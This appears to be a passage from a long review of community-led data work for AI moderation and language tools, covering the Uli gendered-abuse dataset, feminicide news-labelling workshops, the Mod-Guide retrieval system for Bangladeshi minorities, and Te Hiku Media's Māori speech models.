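In every language, annotators agreed least on the directed question, which contains the activists' broader concept. Splitting the question specified only the target's gender, so one annotator may still have imagined a film star and another a Dalit trans woman with a few hundred followers. The paper gives no agreement score for the activists on the original question, so it is unclear whether the split improved agreement.

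The differences between languages are just as hard to explain. Arora and colleagues suggest that the posts differed, that each language group interpreted the guideline in its own way, or that some groups had more varied backgrounds. Alpha does not show whether low agreement comes from confusion about the guideline, which would make it noise, or from varied backgrounds, which would make it partly a sign that the project succeeded in recruiting people with different experience.

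XLM-T learned the labels reasonably well. IndicBERT did poorly in English, where a model that gave every post the same answer could have got similar scores. Such a model's macro F1 can approach 0.5 but never reach it. The experiment did not include a model trained on ordinary crowdworkers' labels for the same posts, so neither result shows that activists' labels make a better filter than anyone else's. The paper does cite Zeerak Waseem's 2016 study of English tweets, in which systems trained on feminist activists' annotations outperformed those trained on amateurs'.

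### Outvoted readings

Each post in the training data had one annotator. For the test data, Arora and colleagues used posts that several people had labelled and took the majority's answer as correct. Taking the majority's answer is standard practice, but it can erase the knowledge the project recruited activists to provide.

Suppose three of the six Hindi annotators, chosen at random, label a post containing a coded insult. If only one of the six recognises the insult, the majority will always label the post harmless. If two recognise it, both will be chosen only 20% of the time, so the post has an 80% chance of being labelled harmless. A model that correctly detects the insult is then marked wrong. Group-aware consensus at least lets a whole opinion group block a statement, but an annotator outvoted two to one cannot block a label.

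Priscilla says that in Tamil many slurs "change even from one city to another". An annotator from the right city may be the only one who knows what a post means, and a majority vote would then reject her label as an error. Her judgment would have no effect on the result, though this is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because no one has disbelieved her out of prejudice.

Training also obscures such readings. If one annotator marks a phrase as abuse and others do not mark it in the posts assigned to them, the model learns some average of their answers, weighted by how many posts each labelled.

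Much of the activists' concept was lost before anybody voted. They had asked the team to consider the speaker, the target and current events, but the dataset contains no information about the speaker or the events, and annotators were told to imagine the target. Removing the handles protected people's privacy, and assuming a marginalised target suits a plugin that marginalised people install for themselves. But an annotator who could see that a reply was to a well-known Muslim reporter would have had to imagine much less. The dataset also omits images and videos, which participants said made up a large proportion of the abuse.

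The paper acknowledges these limits. In response to the problem of outvoting, it notes that the team released every annotator's answers under an anonymous code instead of one verdict per post. Another developer can therefore hide a post if any annotator objected to it, or train a model to predict each annotator separately. This partly solves the problem, but about 80% of the posts had only one annotator, so the files can show which annotators disagreed only for the rest.

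Later users may not take up the offer either. In December 2023, Tattle helped run a public competition with the data, which Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*. Three people had labelled each test post, but the competition website accepted only one correct answer per post, so the organisers had to combine the three labels into one. Nine teams registered and two submitted results. The better result had an F1 of 0.616 on gendered abuse, lower than XLM-T's score in any language. The overview also numbers the two abuse questions in the opposite order from the dataset paper, so it is harder to tell which one the teams were predicting.

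### From labelled tweets to a list of words

Tattle launched Uli in August 2022. The activists had labelled the tweets so that Uli could automatically hide whole tweets, but Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) reported in July that the team had disabled this feature "for now" to concentrate its staff and computing resources. Demonstrations had shown that Uli's features did not fit how people used social media, which was mostly through phone apps instead of a browser. Tattle had involved users in the design, but the tool still did not suit them, as with the chatbots of the Collective Intelligence Project's three communities.

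The registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2024), which certifies open-source projects, still describes Uli as having a machine-learning model for hiding abuse. But Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) mentions only hiding abusive words, and there seems to be no announcement that the earlier feature has returned.

Even while the feature worked, it may not have used the activists' concept of gendered abuse. In January 2022, the team planned to hide only posts marked "yes" on all three questions, which it considered the most egregious. The reply about Afghanistan gets a "no" on the first question, so it would have stayed in the journalist's feed under that rule.

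Uli kept its simpler feature, which covers words from a crowdsourced list of slurs with a black patch. From 2023, four feminist organisations, including the rural news outlet Khabar Lahariya and the queer feminist group Nazariya, helped extend the list. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India Elsewhere* (2024) announced more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on their meaning, use and severity.

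A list of words cannot show that abuse depends on its target, but the notes preserve other things the activists know, such as whether a community has reclaimed a word or friends use it casually. The plugin also shows readers some of this information. In *The Making of Hover-For-Metadata*, George (2025) explains that two early testers, both teachers, pointed out that many people use slurs without knowing what they mean. Uli now displays a slur's severity and the kind of hatred behind it when a reader moves the mouse over the patch. This does more to address hermeneutical injustice than hiding the word would, because someone outside the targeted group learns how the group understands it. Users can also add words to their own lists or ask Tattle to remove one from the shared list.

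Others may use the list without these safeguards. According to the Mozilla Foundation, trust and safety teams use Uli's data to find harmful content. Tattle's *AI Safety Guardrails* describes a system that checks a message against the list and Meta's Llama Guard before passing it to a chatbot. If the message fails, the user has to enter a different question. A list that activists compiled to protect women could therefore block a woman who asks what a slur means, or how to report a man who called her one. Stranisci and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary blocklists, and choosing better words for the list does not remove it. The activists accepted over-moderation on the understanding that users would run the filter themselves.

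### Other ways to define gendered abuse

*Participatory Design for Positive Impact* (Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project, Equally Safe Online, in which British researchers and non-governmental organisations design a taxonomy of gendered abuse together in workshops. The organisations can shape the categories before labelling starts, so they have a say earlier than Uli's annotators did. At first, though, the researchers dealt only with the heads of the organisations, and they had no specific plans to involve participants in designing the model.

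*ALTO* (2026), a collection of African and Levantine posts, takes its categories from the frameworks of United Nations agencies and civil society groups. Its creators had to refine the categories because such frameworks often lack precise definitions. One label records whether a post is directed at or concerns women or other vulnerable groups, and another records whether it does harm. The reply about Afghanistan would count as gendered content if annotators knew that it was addressed to a woman. Categories from an international framework can therefore come close to the Uli activists' idea, but annotators still need the context that the Uli team removed.

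*GENDIS* (2026), which cites the Uli paper, presents a set of YouTube comments about gender labelled by annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Some evidence suggests that the choice of annotators affects the labels. In a pilot study, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, crowdworkers' labels for sexism appeared to be related to their ethnicity, but not to the attitudes researchers measured with psychological questionnaires. A developer who screened annotators for feminist opinions might therefore still miss what people from a particular group would notice.

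Uli's annotators discussed their disagreements only while learning the task. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a project on news about feminicide in which two participants asked to discuss the disagreements with the others after the labelling was over.

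## Workshops on news about feminicide: activists and journalists revise the labels

Activists and scholars coined "feminicide" for killings that officials and newspapers had described as isolated incidents or crimes of passion. In the 1970s, the sociologist Diana Russell began using "femicide" for the killing of women because they are women. According to CNRS News' *Feminicide* (2022), she argued that a crime without a name does not exist. In the 1990s, activists and families began documenting the murders of women and girls in the Mexican border city of Ciudad Juárez. *¡No Fue Suicidio, Fue Feminicidio!* (Soria-Cruz, 2025) describes how the authorities called the killings isolated and blamed the victims' morals and poor judgement, while families and activists disputed both claims.

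In *Por la vida y la libertad de las Mujeres*, the Mexican anthropologist and legislator Marcela Lagarde y de los Ríos (2024) explains why she chose "feminicidio" over "femicidio", the literal translation of Russell's word. In Spanish, "femicidio" sounds like a counterpart of "homicidio" and means only the murder of women. She wanted her term to include the collapse of the rule of law that lets such murders go unpunished and continue for years, and she calls feminicide a crime of the state.

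So the community already had a concept that fitted its experience, but it had to compete with an older one. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that people can suffer this kind of injustice even when an accurate concept is available, because a distorting concept keeps people from applying it. "Crime of passion" is one such distorting concept. A reporter who puts a killing down to jealousy already has an explanation, and so has less reason to ask about earlier threats or about the police who ignored them. One Argentine guide for journalists, Universidad Nacional del Litoral's *Decálogo para el tratamiento periodístico de la violencia contra la mujer*, bans the phrase and adds that crimes of passion do not exist.

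### What participants changed

*Reimagining Data Work* examined whether technology could help reporters avoid such language. Most of the research team belongs to Data Against Feminicide, a project that supports activists who record these killings. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) explains that activists keep their own records because official figures are often missing, incomplete or disputed. *Breaking the silence on femicide* (Cayli Messina, 2022) treats a similar online record in Turkey as a challenge to epistemic injustice, because it publishes what state institutions had concealed. Activists want news coverage to respect the victim, and they also need it to include the facts of the case, because they take much of their information from the news.

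Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists, researchers and others from 35 countries took part in the annotation project. Fifty attended the first online workshop, held in Spanish, English and Portuguese. In small groups, they read news articles, marked good and bad practices with a draft set of labels, and compared their answers. About 30 people attended a Spanish workshop in May 2025, and 14 attended an English one in July. Afterwards, 28 participants labelled more articles on their own and could ask questions in a group chat and on weekly calls.

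The researchers had drafted the labels from press guidelines such as ONU Mujeres' *Guía para la cobertura periodística de femicidios y violencia basada en género* (2023), which stresses that these killings are not isolated cases. Good practices included giving statistics on feminicide or a hotline number. Bad ones included blaming the victim and quoting a neighbour who says the killer was a good father.

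Participants in the first workshop pointed out that the draft labels did not cover the passive voice, which allows a headline to report that a woman "was killed" without mentioning a killer. *Por coberturas más sensibles* (Asppro, 2024), a guide by Puerto Rican journalists, also advises against passive language and asks reporters to recognise the aggressor's responsibility. The researchers added the point, but the published English labels list the passive only as an example under "Excuse perpetrator", alongside justifying the crime. A count of that label therefore combines careless headlines with articles that justify the killing.

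The draft also covered only text. Participants said that pictures influence how people read a story, so the researchers extended the task to images. In a manual on covering violence against women, Iniciativa Spotlight, a programme of the United Nations and the European Union, uses the case of Ingrid Escamilla to discuss images. The Mexican press published leaked photographs of her body in 2020.

Both later workshops discussed a label for articles that dwell on the perpetrator and lack a victim-centred account. A conversation among the Mexican participants shows how hard this label would be to define. They had read an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort. It first called the man a "client" and later a "banquero", a word that suggests somebody powerful even if he only works at a bank. One participant complained that Mexican coverage is all about the victim, with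 almost nothing about the perpetrator, which is the opposite of the complaint behind the label. Both complaints make sense if the objection is to articles that scrutinise the victim's conduct while treating the perpetrator's position with respect. But a label based only on who gets more attention would not be applied to the Mexican article.

The same participant said that good coverage should neither glorify nor demonise the killer. This fits Falbo's point that people often picture rapists as monsters or strangers, and so struggle to apply the word to a "golden boy" such as Brock Turner, the Stanford swimmer whose father praised his character in a letter to the judge. Readers who expect killers to be monsters may likewise struggle to recognise a banker as a killer.

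The Caribbean group discussed a Cuban article about the killing of a 17-year-old mother who lived in a *batey*, a kind of settlement that is usually poor. The article said the killer had struck her several times with a machete. One participant, who compared the coverage with Chile's, had marked this detail as sensationalism. Another, speaking about Puerto Rico, replied that reporters mention the weapon more readily when readers associate it with the poor, and that nearly all recorded feminicides in Puerto Rico in 2023 and 2024 involved guns. The first participant then saw the mention of the machete as "othering" as well as sensationalism, because it portrayed a whole neighbourhood as violent, and proposed changing the definition of "othering".

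This is better evidence that a community's knowledge reached a guideline than most of STELA's rules provide, because the new definition depends on what participants knew about class and place. A classifier may still learn much less than the definition contains. If the training articles mention machetes mostly in poor areas, a model can label them correctly from the word "machete" alone, and it will then also flag a machete killing in a rich suburb.

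### Words and rules that did not travel

The researchers first wanted one set of labels for all three languages, partly because AI systems usually need consistent training data. They wrote the labels in English, their shared working language, although 60% of the people at the first workshop spoke Spanish. Spanish speakers understood the translation of "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, as "crimen pasional".

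The English phrase "crime of passion" is melodramatic, but the Spanish "crimen pasional" also has a legal and political history. Spain's 1973 penal code, for instance, allowed a lighter sentence for someone strongly provoked into a fit of passion. Lagarde y de los Ríos calls "crimen pasional" a misogynist concept that feminist research had to get rid of. A Spanish-speaking annotator therefore has good reason to classify the phrase as excusing the perpetrator, but the translated scheme gave it as an example of lurid style. Although every word in the label had an equivalent, the translation lost the main objection to the phrase.

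"Feminicide" has lost part of its meaning in a similar way. The historian Christelle Taraud told CNRS News that the French use the word for every femicide and have dropped the idea of a crime of the state. Drury (2024), in *Concepts and Contexts*, calls the general form of this problem "hermeneutical bastardization", in which a dominant group adopts a marginalised group's term but rewrites its meaning. Her example is "trans woman". The project's labels carry a milder version of this risk. An article can earn one of them by using either "feminicide" or "femicide", even if it never mentions the state. A separate label for structural problems may cover that omission, but only if annotators look for the state's role when they apply it.

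English-speaking participants raised other names for gender-related killings, such as "honor killing" and "dowry death". These terms can be more specific than "feminicide" about why a particular woman died. But "honor killing", like "crime of passion", describes the murder by the killer's supposed motive. The researchers do not report whether participants wanted to reward or discourage these terms.

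Spanish-speaking participants put more weight on the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America. These definitions give reporters a standard that editors can check, but the standard varies by country. The crime is called "feminicidio" in Mexico and "femicidio" in Guatemala, according to openDemocracy's *Femicide in Mexico and Guatemala*.

The law can also narrow the concept. Under Mexico's federal criminal code, a murder counts as feminicide only if it shows at least one of seven signs that it was gender-based, such as sexual assault, earlier threats or the display of the body in public. None of the seven, as Soria-Cruz lists them, concerns the impunity that led Lagarde y de los Ríos to choose a new word. Prosecutors decide which cases to investigate under this definition, and in 2020 they investigated 940 of the 3,723 reported killings of women as feminicides. Some of the others may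 have had nothing to do with gender, but if a newsroom waits for the official classification, it lets the state decide when to use a word that activists devised partly to accuse the state.

Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of the crime, because countries document crimes differently. *Cómo informar sobre violencias contra las mujeres*, a guide from Bogotá's Secretaría Distrital de la Mujer, tells journalists to leave out places and the means of harm in at least some cases. One participant in the Caribbean group said that locations let activists map killings, but that naming a poor neighbourhood also brings comments that everyone there is violent. The European group had the same difficulty with forensic detail. One researcher found it excessive, yet had used it to work out how a man had controlled his partner before he killed her.

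Press guidelines also conflict over whether to name the victim, so no single "good practice" label can be right for all readers. Some newsrooms print her name to honour her memory. Korean media usually withhold it to protect the family's privacy, and for some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead is a serious violation of custom.

### Tactical consensus

After the first workshop, the researchers gave up on a universal scheme and divided people by language, then by country or region. They hoped this would lead to "tactical consensus", which they define as "a practical agreement, collectively negotiated, that meets the structural requirements of technology development" in a specific context. People with enough shared background agree on labels that are good enough for a purpose, without assuming that the same labels would suit everyone else.

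The exchange about the machete is the best evidence for this approach, because a participant changed a label after hearing a reason, not after being outvoted. The smaller groups made this easier because people did not have to begin by explaining the situation in their country. Dividing the workshops also preserved some differences between languages, since Spanish speakers could insist on legal definitions without imposing them on participants from Nepal or Kenya.

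Results within each language group were more mixed. The published English labels give "exact crime location" as an example of overexposing the victim, so they take one side of the dispute about location. The Latin American participants had much in common, including feminist commitments that, as the researchers acknowledge, reduced friction. The English-speaking group was spread so widely that its discussions rarely led to practical agreement about the labels, though ten of its members still went on to label articles. English had brought them together because many people speak it as a second language, but that was a poor basis for a shared view of the news. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports in the region are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset without Arabic would miss much of the coverage that most needs to change.

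Portuguese speakers made up 8% of the first workshop but have not had one of their own. The researchers were still considering whether they had the capacity to run one. So far, Portuguese speakers' influence on the labels has depended more on whether the researchers could organise a workshop than on any agreement.

It is also unclear how much say the participants had in the final labels. They proposed changes in conversation and on a shared board, and the researchers then analysed the transcripts and revised the labels. The researchers don't describe asking the participants to approve the result. STELA had the same weakness, though here the participants could at least use the revised labels and object again.

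A consensus can be tactical only if people know what they want to achieve. *Reimagining Data Work* later describes it as agreement on the "most politically useful annotation strategy" for a specific goal, but the researchers had deliberately left the goal open. A tool that helps editors revise an article might flag the victim's address for deletion, while one that helps activists find and record cases should extract it. Participants could resolve some of their disputes by choosing between these tools, or by labelling the location neutrally and letting each tool treat it differently. Until they choose, agreeing that the address is "bad" mainly provides the single answer that the software requires.

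The researchers question whether consensus is necessary, and suggest recording annotators' reasons and confidence. Other projects already keep disagreement in the data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Six annotators labelled each tweet, and the organisers tested systems against both the majority label and the spread of answers. If four annotators called a tweet sexist and two did not, a system could earn credit for predicting that split.

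This would preserve the dispute about location better than a fixed rule, but the result depends on who the annotators are. EXIST varied their gender and age, though its organisers noted that cultural background might matter too. Annotators can also only record disagreements that the labels let them express. If a scheme has no label for "dowry death", six annotators can agree on every label and still miss what a reader in Nepal would notice first.

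### Whether to use AI at all

The project has not reported a finished model or tool. The researchers say they are experimenting with technical approaches on the dataset, but *Reimagining Data Work* does not test a model, so it provides no evidence that the new labels change how a model behaves. The 28 people who worked alone labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 readings in total, though some may be of the same article. That could be enough to test an existing language model on the labels, but it is little for training a classifier and far less than Uli's team had.

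The researchers asked from the start where AI or other automation would be unhelpful or unwelcome. In the second round of workshops, participants suggested tools of any kind, including ones without AI. They then imagined a journalist using AI to revise an article and wrote down their fears, concerns, hopes and strategies. They worried that AI would make stories more alike, take the humanity out of the writing and introduce false information. One participant hoped that making the data and a prototype would teach people to read the news critically, "such that the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary."

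A newsroom could already use the labels as a checklist, and an editor who has argued about the machete may not need software to notice a similar detail in another story. But press guidelines have existed for years without ending this kind of coverage, and a reporter on a deadline who ignored a PDF might respond to a warning on the screen. The workshops did not compare a checklist with software.

Participants could speak against AI more freely in these workshops than in most projects, but the workshops still favoured it. The first one opened with talks on how people build AI and on feminist approaches to it, and everyone who answered the feedback survey said that learning about feminist AI was a main reason they joined. People who wanted to avoid AI had little reason to register. The journalist in the exercise was also already using AI, so the exercise was better suited to finding safeguards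 than to deciding whether she should use it.

The participants did not make a decision either. The researchers describe no vote on whether to go ahead and no rule for what would happen if most people objected. The researchers are freer to stop than Uli's team, which had promised its funders machine learning. Experiments with the dataset continue, but whether to build anything is still undecided.

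## Mod-Guide: minority knowledge supplied to a moderation model when it answers

In the feminicide workshops, a participant's reason for objecting to the machete led to a change in a label, but the label doesn't record that reason. Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built and tested *Mod-Guide*, a system that does keep such reasons. It comments on posts that may offend two minorities in Bangladesh, after a search retrieves what members of those minorities wrote about similar posts. Like Community Models, it gives an existing model extra text instead of retraining it. But the text in Mod-Guide explains particular posts, and the model receives only the passages the search selects.

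### 132 posts and what is wrong with them

The two minorities are Hindus, the largest religious minority in mostly Muslim Bangladesh, and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous people, who are mostly Buddhist. Online hostility to minorities is a serious problem there. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) describes a rise in inflammatory content before the February elections and warns that Meta's slow moderation of Facebook could lead to violence. Das and colleagues instead studied what they call insensitive speech, which disregards or belittles a minority's values without being openly hateful.

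Eleven Hindus and eleven Chakma contributed for about a month in late 2024, the Hindus in a secret Facebook group and the Chakma in a secret WhatsApp group. The researchers asked them for posts that people in the majority or a platform's moderators had dismissed as harmless, and for an explanation of what was wrong with each. Contributors drew on scripture, resolutions on Indigenous rights and their own experience. They supplied 53 examples about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. By contrast, *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) builds its "community agents" from Wikipedia texts about each group.

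The contributors chose the examples, and the researchers then translated everything into Bengali, turned screenshots and videos into text, and arranged the results in two spreadsheets. They don't describe asking the contributors to check the finished text. That matters more for the Chakma, because none of the eight researchers is Chakma and seven are Bengali. The Chakma have their own language, but their explanations appear in the collection in Bengali, the majority's language.

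Das and colleagues describe the problem as hermeneutical injustice. Dotson's concept of contributory injustice fits many of these cases better, because the contributors could explain exactly what was wrong with posts that others had dismissed.

### From a post to feedback

In one example, a Muslim user mocked people who were going to temples to guard the idols, and offered to come if anyone needed the idols broken. Islam prohibits idol worship, while many Hindus worship through idols. One contributor explained that even some believers in a formless God use symbols, and quoted the Hindu monk Swami Vivekananda, who said that only the irreligious and the fully enlightened can do without an image.

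Mod-Guide supplies such explanations through retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in five steps:

1. In advance, software cuts the contributors' entries into chunks of up to 512 characters. It converts each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. A user enters a post and picks a role for the model: teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. Each role has its own instructions. The mediator, for example, explains different perspectives and suggests a more respectful wording.
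3. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, writes a short search query.
4. The software converts the query into a vector and fetches the two closest chunks.
5. GPT-4 reads the post, the instructions and the two chunks, and writes its feedback in Bengali.

GPT-4 can normally choose whether to look anything up, but the researchers made it search every time. This was sensible because a model that finds nothing wrong with a post is unlikely to look up why someone else objects to it.

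Acting as a mediator, Mod-Guide replied that the idol post could offend people who value idol worship, because it dismissed the protection of idols and implied disrespect for their faith. Mod-Guide suggested rewriting the post to emphasise respect for different religious practices.

The reply recognises that the post is about idols but omits Vivekananda's point and the offer to break the idols. That offer was more than disrespectful, given the violence against minorities. Das and colleagues cite a newspaper's count of 1,068 attacks on minority homes and businesses in two weeks of August 2024. They do not report which chunks the search fetched, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 never received the explanation or reduced it to a general plea for respect.

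### What the evaluation compared

The researchers gave GPT-4 posts from the collection, with and without retrieval, and asked whether minorities might find them insensitive. With retrieval, the search could return an explanation written about the same post, so the evaluation tested whether GPT-4 can use a ready-made explanation, but not whether the collection helps with a new post. The contributors had also judged every post in the collection insensitive, so the evaluation could not measure how often Mod-Guide flags harmless ones.

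Retrieval changed the answers far more than chance would explain (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵⁴), but the statistical comparison did not measure whether it improved them. Retrieving unrelated passages would probably have changed the answers too.

Two experts, one from each minority, judged the accuracy of the answers to ten randomly chosen posts. Neither had contributed to the collection. The Hindu expert had a qualification in Sanskrit studies and came from an underprivileged caste, and the other worked on Indigenous rights. Das and colleagues report the experts' comments but no scores.

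In response to the statement "Hindus should not worship idols", GPT-4 without retrieval recommended respect for religious beliefs but didn't discuss idols. With retrieval, it explained that some Hindus use idols to express devotion and connect with God. The Hindu expert found most answers from both versions somewhat correct, but thought those with retrieval were less shallow.

Retrieval made a bigger difference to a post about the Chittagong Hill Tracts, the militarised region where most of the Chakma contributors came from. A Bengali user had told people who wanted the army to leave that they didn't know much. Without retrieval, GPT-4 answered that the post "is not hurtful, nor culturally insensitive". With retrieval, it called the post dismissive or condescending and suggested inviting everyone to discuss the issue and learn more. The second expert preferred this answer. This is the paper's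 best evidence that the collection can reverse a verdict, though the passages quoted criticise the post mainly as rude and don't mention why people who have lived alongside the army might want it gone.

In a further study, 15 people from the majority and the minorities judged which of the five roles gave the most useful feedback. Their preferences were related to ethnicity (p = 0.0104). The researchers found no evidence of a relationship with religion (p = 0.596), but the sample was too small to rule one out. Because the study compared only the roles, it does not show whether participants found feedback with retrieval more useful than feedback without it. The two experts were the only members of the minorities who made that comparison.

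### A word the state avoids

One screenshot in the collection used "upojati", literally "sub-nation", a term many Indigenous people find offensive. It also contained a sexual obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, written as an abbreviation of Bengali slang in Latin letters. GPT-4 recommended "Adibashi" or "Indigenous Peoples" instead of "upojati", but it ignored the obscenity both with and without retrieval. Das and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed the image, which was removed in the conversion to text, or that it systematically overlooks Indigenous women's concerns. The missing image is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the obscenity was in the text. GPT-4 may not have recognised the abbreviation.

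The advice about "upojati" comes closest to passing on a concept that others refuse to use. According to Global Voices' *Bangladesh government instructs TV channels not to use the word ‘Indigenous’* (2022), a 2011 constitutional amendment used "upa-jati" and similar terms, and a minister said the government was reluctant to recognise an Adivasi (also spelled Adibashi) identity. In January 2025, the national textbook board removed "Adivasi" from the covers of schoolbooks. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, reports that a group which reportedly favours "Upojati" had demanded the change, and that people protesting against it were then assaulted. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, cites a report that the media have used "adivasi" more often since the previous government fell, but also an activist's view that some politicians have become more hesitant.

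The paper does not make clear whether GPT-4 would have recommended "Adibashi" without the collection. If the advice came from the collection, a platform that wanted to avoid trouble with the government could remove that advice by deleting a few entries.

### Finding the right passage

A collection helps only if the search finds the relevant entry. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) tested this with Bengali questions about farming and 2,882 passages from official publications. A search that compared vectors, as Mod-Guide's does, put the right passage in its top ten for 97% of formally worded safety questions but only 9.3% of farmers' colloquial questions. One farmer asked about chickpea leaves turning yellow and drooping, while the right passage was about "wilt disease".

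Mod-Guide partly guards against this problem by including the offending posts in its entries along with the explanations, so a new sneer in everyday Bengali can match an old one. Because the software may put a post and its explanation in different chunks, the researchers fetch two chunks so that both can be retrieved. Two chunks may not be enough for a long entry. In English translation, the idol post and the explanation that quotes Vivekananda total about a thousand characters, which would fill both chunks or spill into a third.

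Matching words instead of vectors worked much better for the farmers' questions, at 52%. But it failed almost completely when researchers used English questions to search the Bengali passages, while vector search did only slightly worse. Word matching would presumably also struggle with Bengali typed in Latin letters. Combining the two methods gave the best overall result in Bengali, but Reza and colleagues found that it still missed the right passage for 46% of questions.

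The opposite problem arises when nothing in the collection is relevant to a post. Mod-Guide fetches the two closest chunks, and Das and colleagues do not mention a minimum similarity. It might therefore retrieve explanations about the Chakma for a post about the Santal, another Indigenous people. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues had a model check whether retrieved passages were relevant before using them, but this reduced such errors only to a limited extent.

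Even relevant passages can make a model's answer worse. *Knoll* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) describes a browser extension that adds users' own documents to their questions to chatbots. When a question needed outside knowledge, annotators preferred the answer written with the documents 81.5% of the time. But when a user asked only for a grammar check, the extension added the assignment's guidelines, and the chatbot rewrote the essay's content.

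### What the model does with the passage

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found that models trained mostly on majority text do not necessarily disregard a minority's explanation. They asked three models for advice in 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift at once. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted the country's documented norm.

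| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When no country was specified, the models defaulted to norms like those of the United States and other English-speaking countries. Stating the true norm largely overcame this, which is encouraging for retrieval. But stating a false norm also overrode what the models had learned. When the researchers blocked the false norm inside the models, the correct answer usually came back. So a model will probably follow a community's passage, but it will follow a hostile or mistaken one nearly as readily. Whoever controls the collection of passages therefore has a great deal of influence over the answers.

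The models also followed an unfamiliar norm more often when the prompt named the norm's country of origin. So each passage in a collection like Mod-Guide's should probably identify whose view it gives, in case the software separates it from the rest of its entry.

These norms were simple, however, and described countries rather than minorities within them. "Do not open the gift yet" is much harder to misread than an argument about why people worship through images. *CultureForest* (2026) found that leading models scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions about cultural norms but did much worse when they had to write their own answers. It concludes that models are limited by how they use cultural knowledge as well as by how much they have.

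People from the culture may not notice an improvement either. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recruited nine people from each of ten countries to rate model-written stories set in their country. The raters did not find the stories more culturally informed when the model used a curated collection or a web search. Web search raised the model's scores on tests of cultural facts, but it also made the model more likely to choose stereotypes. This is a reason to prefer even a small community-written collection to web search results.

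### Size, upkeep and values

Das and colleagues argue that dismissing their collection because it is small would repeat the exclusion that left minorities with so little data. They compare it to a penguin, which is a less typical bird than a robin but still a bird. A collection covering more minorities would be a better example of its kind, and they plan to include groups such as the Marma and the Santal. Their argument is a good reason to value the 132 entries, but Mod-Guide can't retrieve explanations that nobody has written, and the researchers acknowledge that the collection's small size may limit what it retrieves.

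Mod-Guide uses retrieval instead of further training partly because people can trace feedback to an entry and update the collection as a community's views change. An entry also has room for reasons that a short rule leaves out, such as the STELA participant's point about services to Black schools. But the paper does not explain how contributors can amend or withdraw their entries. Knoll's users keep ownership of their documents and can maintain them together, so they don't depend on a research team for corrections.

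Choosing what goes into a collection also means taking sides. Most of the Hindu contributors came from underprivileged castes, which the researchers welcome as a counterweight to Brahminical interpretations of Hinduism. Upper-caste contributors might have explained the same posts differently. The researchers warn that people disagree about what is insensitive, and that even moderation informed by a community can reproduce power inequalities or reduce a minority to a fixed set of traits.

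The statement that Hindus should not worship idols illustrates the difficulty. The Hindu expert pointed out that some schools of Hinduism reject idols, but thought it could be insensitive for an outsider to prescribe a single view. Mod-Guide, like Uli's classifier, receives the text but not the author's identity, so it cannot distinguish a Hindu reformer from a hostile outsider unless the user says who is speaking.

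## Te Hiku Media and Pacific projects: communities that control the data and the model

Hindu and Chakma contributors wrote the explanations in Mod-Guide, but researchers kept the collection and OpenAI owned the model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps its own recordings and trains its own models on them. Its best-known model turns spoken te reo Māori (the Māori language) into text. This work is relevant here because the community decides what to build, who builds it and what it is for, although the model has no constitution or list of values like one written for a chatbot.

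### From a radio archive to a speech model

Te Hiku Media has belonged to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North since it began in 1990. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the station's own history, describes a programme of interviews with elders, intended mainly to let people hear the Māori language as spoken in the region. In 2013, a meeting of elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started the station's move to digital technology. An online archive made sense because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North.

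In 2017, Te Hiku staff began transcribing interviews with elders and explaining the local idioms. The work was so slow that the station wanted a computer to do it. Slides by its technology chief, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), explain that large companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in Māori, so Te Hiku had to build its own models.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. The station had too few interviews with elders, and it also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In 2018, it ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), in which volunteers read phrases aloud. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an NVIDIA blog post, reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases. The recordings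 came to more than 300 hours. Te Hiku's own papers report nearly 400 hours of training data for the first model, perhaps because people kept contributing after the ten days.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, write from inside Te Hiku about what happened next. The training data grew to 5,000 hours, and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The usual formula for this rate is

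WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words in the model's transcript, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The model used to make more than one error in every four words and now makes about one in ten. NVIDIA gives its accuracy as 92% for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

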